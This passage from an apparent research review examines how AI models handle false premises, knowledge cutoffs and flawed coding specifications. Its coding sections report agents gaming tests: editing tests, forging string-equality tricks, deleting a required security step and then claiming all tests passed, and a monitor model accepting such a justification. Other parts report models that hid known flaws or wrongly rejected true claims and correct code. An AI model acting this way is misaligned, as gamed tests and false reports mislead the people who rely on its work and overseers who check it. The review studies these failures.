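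Some results are more encouraging. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models on 3,033 claims made between August 2024 and February 2025 and found that GPT-4o performed strongly, including on claims about events after its training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, refused to judge more of them, which is better than calling them false. But fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful, so a model can do well on claims they have picked by labeling most of them false.

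None of these studies measures how often an assistant wrongly corrects someone who mentions a real recent event while asking for something else. Researchers could test this by putting a random sample of recent events into ordinary requests, such as the letter about the merger, and adding matched requests about invented events. They would then count how often the assistant disputes a real event and how often it accepts an invented one, with search on and off.

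### Dates, searches and wording

The easiest remedy is for the developer to put today's date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this works well when the model is asked what year it is. A small model trained with a date in its instructions gave the correct year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the other models they tried, scored 100% and 53.3% on the same two measures.

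Most of those target years, which ran from 1900 to 2250, were decades away from the training data, so moving a model's sense of the present by a year or two may be easier. Choosing between "was" and "will" is also quite different from denying a news story. Still, the Bing exchange shows that a model can give the right date and then ignore it. The date helps only if the model also compares it with its cutoff and concludes that it shouldn't expect to have a record of recent events. Since cutoffs are unreliable, the model should allow a wide margin.

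Searching before objecting helps more. CJR notes that companies avoid searching on every query because it is slow and expensive, but an assistant could search only when it is about to tell a user that something recent didn't happen. In the earlier calculation for ordinary users, the assistant suspected mistakes in 97 of 1,000 instructions. Checking them all would take 97 searches, or fewer if it checked only suspicions about recent facts.

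A search that finds no report of an event is evidence that it didn't happen only if a report would have turned up otherwise. An empty search therefore means very little for a local event an hour old. Suppose a search finds 95% of the 900 real events after the cutoff and none of the 100 invented ones. A model that denied every event missing from the results would be wrong about 45 of 145, or 31%. That is far better than the 90% error rate from denying all 1,000 without searching. The model can then say "I couldn't find any report of this", but the search doesn't justify saying "this didn't happen".

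If the assistant can't search, it can still describe its limits accurately. For the merger, it could write the letter and flag the unconfirmed part: "My information ends in September 2024, so I can't confirm the merger. Please check the details before you send this." Perplexity mentioned a date in its reply about Maduro, but then told the user that reports of his capture were probably misinformation. It should have given the date as the reason it couldn't tell whether the reports were true.

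*CANDY* (2025), which tested how well models fact-check Chinese misinformation, found that they acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

### Invented events

An assistant that never questions recent news will help people spread false stories. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to summarise Elon Musk's 2026 keynote lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Musk gave no such lecture, but the model reported that he had stressed decentralised coordination among AI agents. When the researchers used a method meant to encourage correction, the model replied that the lecture did not occur.

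That reply was true, but the model had no way to verify it. The paper appeared in May 2026, when no model's training data could have covered the year. A model trained to give this answer would also deny that a real lecture existed, as ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured.

The assistant can help without either believing the user or contradicting them. If the user wants a letter that mentions a merger, the assistant can rely on the user's word that the merger happened and present it as the user's own statement. Summarising a lecture requires knowing what the speaker said, so if the assistant has no record of the lecture and can't find one, it should say so and ask for a transcript rather than make up the contents. It can do this without deciding whether the lecture took place.

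Some made-up claims conflict with facts that can't have changed, so an assistant can reject them whatever its training cutoff. An example is a report that a politician who died in 1990 gave a speech last week.

Searching also helps a model answer correctly when it doesn't notice that a question contains a false premise. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four models on questions with false premises about same-day news. Grok 4 spotted the false premise 59% of the time but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because its searches often found the right information. GPT-5 spotted it 36% of the time and answered 19% correctly.

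Making a model more suspicious can lead it to doubt true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues also gave their models a briefing on the persuasive tricks common in misinformation. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, this lowered belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 without lowering belief in false ones. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, the model distinguished true claims from false ones much better than it had with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini also did best with both parts, rating true claims 4.69 and invented ones 2.63. However, the invented claims came from another AI model, and a false claim that uses no persuasive tricks might still be believed.

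A request can also mix true and invented claims. After Maduro's capture, people shared a picture of American soldiers in fatigues escorting him. In *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, Tuquero (2026) traced the picture to a user who said he had made it with AI. If someone asks an assistant to post that picture with a caption about the capture, the assistant should accept that the capture happened once a search confirms it, but check where the picture came from before posting anything.

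## Whether models correct false premises in questions and tasks

Suppose a user asks, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" Einstein won it for his work on the photoelectric effect, long before any model's knowledge cutoff. A model could still reply with an accurate account of why relativity mattered and leave the user believing that the prize was for relativity.

The question "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" contains a false presupposition. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) defines a presupposition as a condition that a speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept already. Here, the user expects the model to accept that the prize was for relativity. "Did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" doesn't presuppose this, because "no" is an ordinary answer to it. The "why" question has no correct direct answer, so a good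 reply is to deny the presupposition and say what the prize was for. Kaplan, who built the CO-OP database program, called this a corrective indirect response. Tasks can have false presuppositions too, as when a user asks for an essay on how relativity won Einstein the prize.

To correct a user who assumes Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, a model must have the fact about what the prize was for, detect that the question conflicts with it, and point this out even though the user asked for something else. A failure at any step can produce the same fluent answer about relativity, but the remedies differ. If the model lacks the fact, a search may help. If it has the fact but misses the conflict, it should check the request before answering. If it detects the conflict but doesn't mention it, its developer needs to change its training or instructions. Researchers can test whether the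 model has the fact by asking it separately what the prize was for. It is much harder to tell whether the model missed the conflict or detected it and didn't mention it, because researchers usually see only the reply.

### From missing knowledge to missed conflicts

Yu and colleagues collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rested on a false presupposition, which the researchers identified partly by using the most popular reply to each question. One question, for example, wrongly assumed that power plants store current. The models of the time were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but struggled to judge whether the presupposition was true, largely because they had trouble finding the relevant passages in a large body of text.

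*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) described a different failure, in which models had the knowledge to recognize a false premise but mishandled questions that assumed it. Its dataset, FalseQA, contains questions like "How many eyes does the sun have?" According to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), half of FalseQA's 4,730 questions have false premises. The rest are answerable questions built from the same templates, so a model that objected to every question would get them wrong.

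*FreshLLMs* (2023) found that models of all sizes, from 770 million to 540 billion parameters, did badly on questions with false premises. It tested them on FreshQA, a dataset that also includes questions about recent facts. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, cite CREPE, FalseQA and another 2023 dataset, (QA)², as evidence that even models trained to find false presuppositions couldn't do so reliably.

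### The same premise alone and inside a task

Newer models correct most false premises that are presented alone. *Knowing but Not Correcting*, the source of the invented Musk lecture example, tested whether they still do so when the premise is part of a routine task. The researchers gave eight models 300 false premises, first alone and then within a task. The task versions added background ("I am writing my graduation thesis"), a format or length requirement, and an instruction that discouraged extra comment.

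One false premise was that Tesla's Model S launched in 2008. When the user gave only the request, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the user added that the text was for a literature review and asked the model to stick to what they had outlined, it wrote a formal paragraph about the car's "public debut" in 2008.

| Model | Premises corrected when alone | Share of those accepted in at least one task version | Share of all premises accepted in a single task prompt |
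|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 90% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 47% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 46% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 31% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 19% | 4% |

The third column gives the paper's main finding, that between 19% and 90% of the corrections are lost. But the researchers tried up to ten task versions of each premise and counted the correction as lost if the model accepted the premise in any of them. Trying more versions raises that figure quickly. A model with a 20% chance of accepting each version, independently of the others, would accept at least one of ten 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

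The last column comes from a separate experiment with one complete task prompt per premise, and it better reflects what a user would see in a single request. GPT-5.1 has the worst result in the third column but accepted half as many premises as DeepSeek-V3.2 in the last. The added task wording still had a large effect, since without it none of the six models in that experiment accepted more than 5% of the premises outright.

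### Silence the user asked for

The models may have stayed silent partly because the prompts discouraged comment. The researchers tested each part of the task wording separately. On average, the background raised outright acceptance by 0.4 percentage points, a length limit by 8.9, and a mild instruction against extra comment by 10.1. All the parts together raised it by 32.6.

Stronger instructions had much larger effects. With a 50-word limit and no instruction about comments, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the premises. It accepted 61% when the prompt also discouraged checking, with wording such as "no need to verify the basics", and 90% when the user told it to state the claim as fact without caveats. In the last case, the model is doing roughly what the user ordered, and a developer could reasonably want that. OpenAI's rules, for example, let an explicit instruction override the default that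 the model should not withhold important information.

Someone who makes a milder request, such as "no disclaimers needed", probably wants to avoid a paragraph of routine hedging. They couldn't have meant to rule out correcting a wrong date in their thesis, because they believe the date is right.

Obedience also can't explain why some models accept more false premises when given a length limit. With a limit and no instruction against comment, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 25% of the premises, Gemini 3 Flash 18% and GPT-5.1 9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted none. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason either, since a correction takes only one sentence and even a limit of 3,000 words had an effect. In another experiment, where every prompt mildly discouraged comment, Gemini accepted 40% of the premises with that limit and 15% with no limit. Perhaps a word count makes the request look more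 like a piece of writing to produce than a claim to check.

Sathyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern with about 13,000 claims, many of them true. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Across all five, models that write out their reasoning before replying failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the request demanded an article, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Such a demand is a different kind of pressure, but it doesn't tell the model not to object.

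### Premises and labels written by models

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 300 premises in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. The researchers asked it for errors subtle enough that a model might accept them under the pressure of a task, and they reviewed each premise by hand. The results therefore don't measure how often assistants miss the mistakes people usually make.

Another model graded the replies, using a note that stated what was false. On a sample of 200, it agreed with human labels 93.5% of the time about whether the reply had corrected the error. That is good agreement, but the grades depend on the note being right. One sample question in the paper asks for the key points of Einstein's acceptance speech for his Nobel Prize for relativity. The note is correct that the prize was for the photoelectric effect. But Einstein's Nobel lecture, given in Gothenburg in 1923, was about relativity, so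 a summary of it would be partly right. The ideal reply would summarise the lecture and correct the reason for the prize.

The claim that models "know" a premise is false is weakest for invented products. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of premises about made-up product versions, such as "GPT-6.5", but only 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person. A model that denied such a product existed may only have been guessing from the lack of any record, as with the Musk lecture.

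The grading also counts silent correction as a success. If a model changed 2008 to 2012 without telling the user, the thesis would have the right date, but the user might repeat the wrong one elsewhere.

### Evidence from inside the model

The researchers then examined Qwen3.5-9B on 134 false premises that it corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they appeared in a task. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token's hidden state draws on the tokens before it.

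The model's hidden states for the false premise were almost the same in both versions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The premises' perplexity, which measures how unexpected text is to a model, was also strongly correlated between the two versions, at 0.96.

At the last token before the reply, the hidden states for the two versions overlapped in the early layers and were clearly separate by the middle ones. In the early layers, that token attended to the premise only about 60% as much in the task version as when the premise stood alone. In later layers, it attended to the premise at least twice as much. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error, but that the task diverts attention from it until the model has settled on complying.

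The near-identical hidden states suggest that the model processed the premise the same way both times, but they don't show that it recognised the premise as false. The researchers could have tested for recognition by comparing false premises with true ones in the same tasks. Surprise isn't enough evidence of recognition, since an unusual name can also cause it.

The separation in the middle layers is also hard to interpret. All the corrected prompts were bare and all the accepted ones contained task wording, so the hidden states might have separated because the prompts were worded differently. Comparing task prompts that the model corrected with task prompts that it accepted would be more informative.

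The model corrected the same premises when they stood alone, which suggests that it had the relevant knowledge, at least for older facts. It may have failed to notice the conflict in the task, or noticed it and not mentioned it. Sathyanathan and colleagues found some evidence of the second possibility when they read the written reasoning behind 240 replies in which two models had supported false claims. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases, and in 43% the models selectively presented supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts.

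Some models seem to catch more errors when prompted to check. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, researchers made models begin their replies to a sample of requests with "Wait a minute". Although the phrase supplied no missing facts, the models then challenged more of the false statements. In English, some models did so as often as when asked directly whether a statement was true. Some of the added objections were false alarms.

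### Restoring corrections by changing hidden states

*Knowing but Not Correcting* also tested two ways of getting models to correct false premises without retraining them. For one of these, Correction Direction Steering, the researchers took 30 new pairs of prompts, each with a false premise alone and the same premise in a task. They subtracted the hidden states for the task prompts from those for the premise-only prompts, averaged the differences, and added the average to the model's hidden state at a middle layer as it generated each token.

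Their other method, Dynamic Payload Amplification, needs no prepared pairs. It finds the part of the prompt whose share of attention rises most between the early and late layers, which is usually the false premise. It then averages the hidden states over that part and adds the result to the model's state at the final layer, which gives the premise more influence on the reply.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: premises corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: reasoning test score | Llama 3.1 8B: premises corrected |
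|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 78% | 40% |
| Instruction to check facts | 21% | 79% | 38% |
| Correction Direction Steering | 58% | 61% | 54% |
| Dynamic Payload Amplification | 33% | 87% | 50% |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers chose the 134 premises it had accepted. Its figures also include partial challenges, while those for Llama include only full corrections. Steering Qwen worked much better than telling it to check facts, but Qwen's score on a general reasoning test fell by 17 points. The higher score under amplification may be partly an artefact, since the researchers left out answers that ran past the length limit.

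The direction added in steering is the difference between prompts without task wording and prompts with it, so steering might partly make the model behave as if the task instructions weren't there, rather than make it more willing to correct false premises. The researchers showed that a random direction of the same strength worked far less well, but they didn't report whether the steered model still kept to the requested format or began objecting to true premises. A developer would need to know both before using either method.

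### A model that invents answers on the device

The models in *Knowing but Not Correcting* corrected at least 80% of the false premises presented on their own. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested a much smaller model, with about three billion parameters, that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. Given 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist, the model challenged the premise or declined to answer 30.9% of the time. The other 69.1% of the time, it invented an answer and rated its confidence at 80 out of 100 or higher.

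Three other small models invented answers to questions with false premises far less often than Apple's model, at 26.4% for Gemma, 12.7% for Llama and 7.3% for Ministral. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap, since Gemma gave confident wrong answers to ordinary factual questions almost as often as Apple's model (66.0% and 67.9%). Nor does a general failure to decline requests, since Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts.

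The comparison has some weaknesses. Apple's model had to fill in a structured form, while the others ran on remote servers without that constraint. A program graded the replies by searching for set patterns of words, so it could have missed a correction in unusual wording. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of Apple's software they tested. But on 150 answerable questions, Apple's model wrongly declined only 0.7% of the time.

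On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it did not help identify errors. Pandey and colleagues therefore had the model answer each question five times and withhold the answer if the versions disagreed. On 76 of the false-premise questions, this reduced the rate of confidently invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%.

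This works because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. It should work less well for a common misconception, which a model may repeat five times in the same words. The method also made the model much less useful, because it answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions, though accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. And an app that just withholds an answer doesn't tell the user that the premise was false.

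### Nonsense questions and newer models

A test called BullshitBench includes more recent models. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes the test's 100 questions as nonsense that uses real technical terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Across 88 combinations of model and setting, clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, which agreed about 80% of the time.

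In May 2026, petergpt added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to *BullshitBench v2*, the test's online repository. The model pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions and partly on 39. A partial reply points out some problems but still engages with the question, so it is a kind of flag-and-proceed. Counting these partial replies, GPT-5.5 flagged 73 questions. But proceeding makes less sense here than it would for a letter with a wrong date, because a nonsense question has no useful answer.

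In this test, letting a model reason for longer often didn't help, and it made the results worse for several families of models. Sathyanathan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. The questions may explain the difference. A model that thinks for longer about a false claim may recall a fact that contradicts it. There may be no such fact to recall for a nonsense question, and the model can use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead.

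### The cost to true premises

All 100 BullshitBench questions are nonsense, so a model could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that much of the field has the same problem, because researchers have largely measured progress on questions with false presuppositions, while most real questions have true ones. In a common method, the model lists what a question presupposes and checks each item. When the checking is weak, the model rejects true presuppositions because it can't prove them, and its answers to ordinary questions get worse.

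Sathyanathan and colleagues did include true claims, and one model they tested shows this trade-off. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 8B rejected 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but accepted only 70% of true ones, down from 77%.

How often a model's objections are right depends on how often users are wrong. Suppose a model objects to 90% of false premises and 10% of true ones. If a quarter of the questions have false premises, as on the Reddit forum, three-quarters of its objections will be right. Yu and colleagues found false premises in fewer than 5% of the questions in another dataset, whose makers had probably filtered out such questions. At 5%, only about a third of the model's objections would be right.

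## Whether coding assistants question flawed specifications

A specification describes what a program should do. It can rest on a false premise, like the request for an essay on Einstein's prize, but it can also have flaws that fact-checking would not reveal. If a coding agent implements a flawed specification without comment, the program repeats the mistake every time it runs.

### Four kinds of flaw

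Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to write a checkout function. Each voucher takes $10 off an item, and customers may use as many vouchers as they like. The owner wants to clear old stock and make a profit on every sale.

This rule defeats its stated purpose. With three vouchers, a $25 item costs −$5, so the shop pays the customer to take it. But a program can follow the rule exactly, because it contains no contradiction.

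If the owner adds that no item may sell for less than $5, the requirements contradict each other, because the same $25 item with three vouchers has no permitted price.

A request can also be impossible without containing a contradiction. For example, no function can determine from an order alone whether the customer will return the item.

In the fourth kind of flaw, the tests disagree with the description. A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and checks the output. Under the voucher rule, a $25 item with two vouchers costs $5. If a test requires $15, either the test or the rule is wrong, and the agent may have no way to tell which.

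Task descriptions more often leave out something the tests depend on than contradict the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used set of coding tasks, which found 15 whose instructions contradicted a test and 141 whose tests depended on names, files or behaviour that the instructions didn't mention. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of another set, in which 10% of 300 tasks lacked information the agent needed. An omission usually calls for a clarifying question, since the user hasn't claimed anything false. Many experiments plant contradictions rather than omissions, so they test what seems to be the rarer flaw.

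### The voucher rule with and without a flag

An agent that complies without comment writes a function that subtracts $10 for each voucher. The owner has supplied two tests, one with a single voucher and an expected total of $15, and one with two vouchers and an expected total of $5. Both pass, and the agent reports that the work is done. Neither test covers a third voucher, which brings the total to -$5, and the owner discovers this only from the accounts.

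The assistant could silently correct the flaw by stopping the price at zero. The shop would then give items away, which also defeats the owner's purpose, though the change looks harmless. The owner might have preferred a minimum price or a limit of two vouchers, but wouldn't know there was a choice to make.

A useful warning could read: "With three vouchers, a $25 item costs −$5. I've followed the rule as written. Do you want a minimum price, or a limit on vouchers?" The owner can check this with simple arithmetic. A warning that the discount logic "may not handle all edge cases" would also be true, but the owner would have to find the problem again.

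### Why agents tend to stay silent

Researchers usually score coding agents by whether their code passes a set of tests. An agent that correctly reports a faulty test therefore gets the same zero as one that writes broken code, while an agent that cheats to pass the test gets full marks. If developers train models on similar scores, they reward them for not reporting problems. Wu and Fard pointed out in *HumanEvalComm* (2024) that, to their knowledge, every existing code generation benchmark had the model write code directly, with no chance to ask for more information.

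Agents also have good reason to treat the specification as correct, because it is often their only evidence of what the user wants. An agent that writes its own tests for the voucher function will probably derive them from the voucher rule, so a test with three vouchers would require −$5 and the code would pass. In many runs, nobody is reading the agent's output as it works. An agent may work through a queue of tasks overnight, or return bare code to another program, as in OpenAI's find_minimum example.

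### Planted faults in short problems

Wu and Fard rewrote 164 short Python problems by hand to make each one ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. One original problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. In the inconsistent version, the text still says to add 1, but the worked examples add 2. The prompt let the model either write code or ask questions.

The models wrote code in more than 60% of their responses. ChatGPT asked a question about 32% of the incomplete problems but only 6% of the inconsistent ones. Yet 53% of its programs for the inconsistent problems passed the original tests, compared with 66% for the unaltered problems. So it often followed the text and ignored the examples without mentioning the conflict, which would leave the user with working code and uncorrected examples.

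The researchers also built an agent around ChatGPT that examined each problem for things to clarify. It asked questions about 73% of the flawed problems, but also questioned sound ones. The agent's success rate on the unaltered problems was only 27%, because the scoring required code in the first reply.

These models are now very old. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 newer models on 1,800 problems. They inserted a misleading comment or hint in a third of the problems and deleted something the model needed from the rest. When the prompt didn't tell the models to check for errors, the share of flaws they reported ranged from 12% (o4-mini) to 57% (DeepSeek-R1). When it did, the range was 46% to 81%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 23% to 81%.

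A jump that large suggests that GPT-4.1 could find most of the flaws but either didn't look for them or didn't mention them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), a similar test that isn't limited to code, found that some models did spot flaws without mentioning them. A model told to look for errors may also find more of them in sound problems, but both of the rates that Li and colleagues report are for flawed problems only, so they don't measure this effect.

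### Tests that contradict the description

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the task. In one version, they changed a test's expected result, say from 4 to 5. In the other, they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so the same input had to produce both 4 and 5. They altered the tests for 103 programming puzzles and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects.

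The researchers told the agents to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. They counted any run that passed the altered tests as cheating, since an agent could pass only by violating the description or tampering with the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of runs with a changed test. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of runs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%.

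Some of the tricks were crude, such as editing the test, and others were elaborate. GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that it could match two different strings at once. In another task, the description called for replacing outdated setting names in a web framework, but an altered test gave an outdated name priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did the same and justified it as backward compatibility. Another model, which the researchers had asked to look for cheating, accepted that explanation.

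*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used similar tasks and reported an 81% cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. In one case, an agent had instructions to keep a security step that resets a user's session identifier. The agent removed the step to pass a corrupted test, then reported that all tests passed.

Cheating rates don't directly measure how often agents flag a problem. An agent that tries honestly and fails the impossible test doesn't count as cheating, even if it never mentions the conflict, but an agent that edits a test counts as cheating even if it admits the edit. A better measure would be whether the agent tells the user in its final message which test and requirement conflict.

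### Giving agents a way to report the conflict

The prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the procedure made stopping difficult. After each failed submission, the agent received the list of failed tests and another turn, up to a limit. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried letting agents end the run immediately by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention" if they found an error in the task.

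On the tasks with contradictory tests, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. So the OpenAI models must have been able to detect a problem in many of the runs where they would otherwise have cheated. However, the offer also hinted that tasks might contain errors, and every task in this set did. Performance on the original, sound tasks fell a little, possibly because the agents gave up on some of them.

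The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the most permissive prompts. A strict prompt telling them to stop and explain reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real work, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model opt out made far more difference on those tasks than a stricter prompt did.

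In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied agents that consider a design that meets a requirement, then settle for one that doesn't because it seems good enough. They changed whom the agent thought it was reporting to. In one task, a function had to repair failed entries in a record while preserving the good ones. The agent chose a design that could overwrite good entries, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable".

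The agent is at fault here, since the requirement was sound. But agents sometimes gave a perceived conflict between two requirements as their reason, and a user would want to know about that even if the conflict wasn't real. Before the agent wrote any code, Wang and Zhang messaged it as if they maintained the task description and asked where it had decided to handle a requirement differently from what the description stated. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 90 such choices in 61 of 113 tasks, including 13 that involved a perceived conflict. In a second message, Wang and Zhang withdrew the claim about who had sent the first and had the agent recheck each choice.

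With both messages, the agent completed 49.6% of the tasks. When the researchers asked the same question without giving the agent the role of adviser to the maintainers, it completed 43.4%, no more than it did without any message. Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent working as a developer sees nothing to report about a choice it has already accepted. The gap is only seven tasks, each version was run once, and completion rates don't measure the number or quality of reports. Still, asking an agent what it decided may work better than asking whether it made a mistake.

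### Bad advice in a sound task

A user can also describe the problem correctly but suggest the wrong solution. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds plausible but wrong suggestions, such as "I think the issue is in...", to existing tasks. An agent could ignore the advice and still solve the task.

| Model | Bug reports solved, original | Bug reports solved, with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% |
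| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% |

The agents could run the code and discover that the advice was wrong, which probably limited the damage. Agents still solved at least half of the bug reports when the researchers ordered them to follow the bad suggestion. On a harder set, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with bad advice than without it.

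When agents followed a wrong suggestion, they usually accepted it as fact without examining it (54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model). In 2% to 19% of cases, they had doubts but complied anyway. So in most of these failures, the agent had no concern to report.

The pattern was different in simulated customer service, where a customer might insist that upgrading to business class would solve a problem with a flight. In their private reasoning, the agents recognised the flaw in about 92% of conversations. The three Gemini models failed to tell the customer in 23% to 34% of those cases. Wu and colleagues didn't report the same figure for coding. Company rules also forbade many of the customers' requests, which may make the flaw easier to recognise than a wrong theory about a bug.

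The scores in the table also don't measure whether the agent tells the user that the advice was wrong. An agent that ignores the bad advice and fixes the bug without mentioning that it departed from the advice gets full marks, but the user still believes the wrong explanation.

### Mistakes that nobody catches later

An agent that doesn't raise a problem at the start may not find it later. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, each in a fresh conversation and with no feedback. The requests were sound, so that any errors would be the agents' own. Agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, and they ever fixed only 14% to 33% of the failures on hidden tests. When models judged whether a finished program was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

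A flawed requirement is probably at least as hard to catch afterwards, because the code would match the request. A later agent that found a voucher rule in the project would have little reason to question it if it looked deliberate.

### Checking a task before work starts

Biyani and Dvijotham look for conflicts between the description and the tests before the coding agent begins. One agent reads the description without seeing the tests and translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second agent translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. Lean then checks whether the translated description fails any translated test. If it does, the user gets a proof of the conflict that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

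The proof covers only the translations, which can be wrong. The researchers read 60 of them and judged 52 faithful to the task. They also tried the method on 22 real conflicts from GitHub. It identified nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve.

For comparison, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the description, code and tests and asked whether the task was conflicted, taking the majority of five answers. It identified 60.2% of the planted conflicts and raised false alarms on 2.3% of sound tasks. The proof method identified slightly fewer conflicts, 57.0%, and raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks. It cleared only 8.1% of conflicted tasks because it was inconclusive on the other 34.9%.

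Which is better depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose 100 of 2,000 tasks are conflicted:

| What the user hears about | Conflicts flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found by asking the model | 60 | 44 | 58% |
| Conflicts found by the proof method | 57 | 114 | 33% |
| The same, plus inconclusive results | 92 | 456 | 17% |

Flagging the inconclusive results catches nearly every flawed specification, but five in six flags are false alarms. That might suit a team about to let an agent work unsupervised on a payment system. For most work, asking the model first seems better, with a proof as extra evidence where one is available.

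Both approaches look for a conflict between the description and the tests, and Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the description is right. The original voucher rule agrees with the owner's two tests, so neither approach is designed to catch it.

### Finding faults in correct code

A model that looks for conflicts can also invent them. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, showed three models a requirement with a correct program and asked whether the program met it. They used three prompts. One asked for a verdict, one added an explanation, and one also asked for a corrected program if the model found a fault. On the original versions of the 164 problems that Wu and Fard had altered, the models wrongly rejected many of the correct programs:

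| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 78.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of the decline comes from GPT-4o, although Jin and Chen describe it as consistent across models and datasets. On another set of problems, Claude rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain itself. All three models are well out of date.

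Every program in the test was correct, so a model that approved everything would have got a perfect score, and the test couldn't show whether the longer prompts also helped the models find real faults. But the results suggest a risk in asking for a correction along with the verdict, because the request implies that something needs correcting. A prompt that had the model describe the requirement, describe what the code does, and then compare the two cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate to 14.6%, while Claude's stayed at 22.0%.

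Newer agents still make a related error. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote checks for programs based on a specification. None wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. In the shop example, an agent might add a check that no price falls below zero and report the voucher function as broken, even though the owner meant customers to keep the extra $5 as store credit.

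## Whether to proceed with a warning or stop and ask

A coding agent that suspects a fault in the voucher rule can write the function and mention the fault when it delivers the work, or it can ask the shop's owner before it starts. The better choice depends largely on how much of the damage the owner could still undo after reading a late warning.

### The cost of each response

A simple decision rule needs five quantities:

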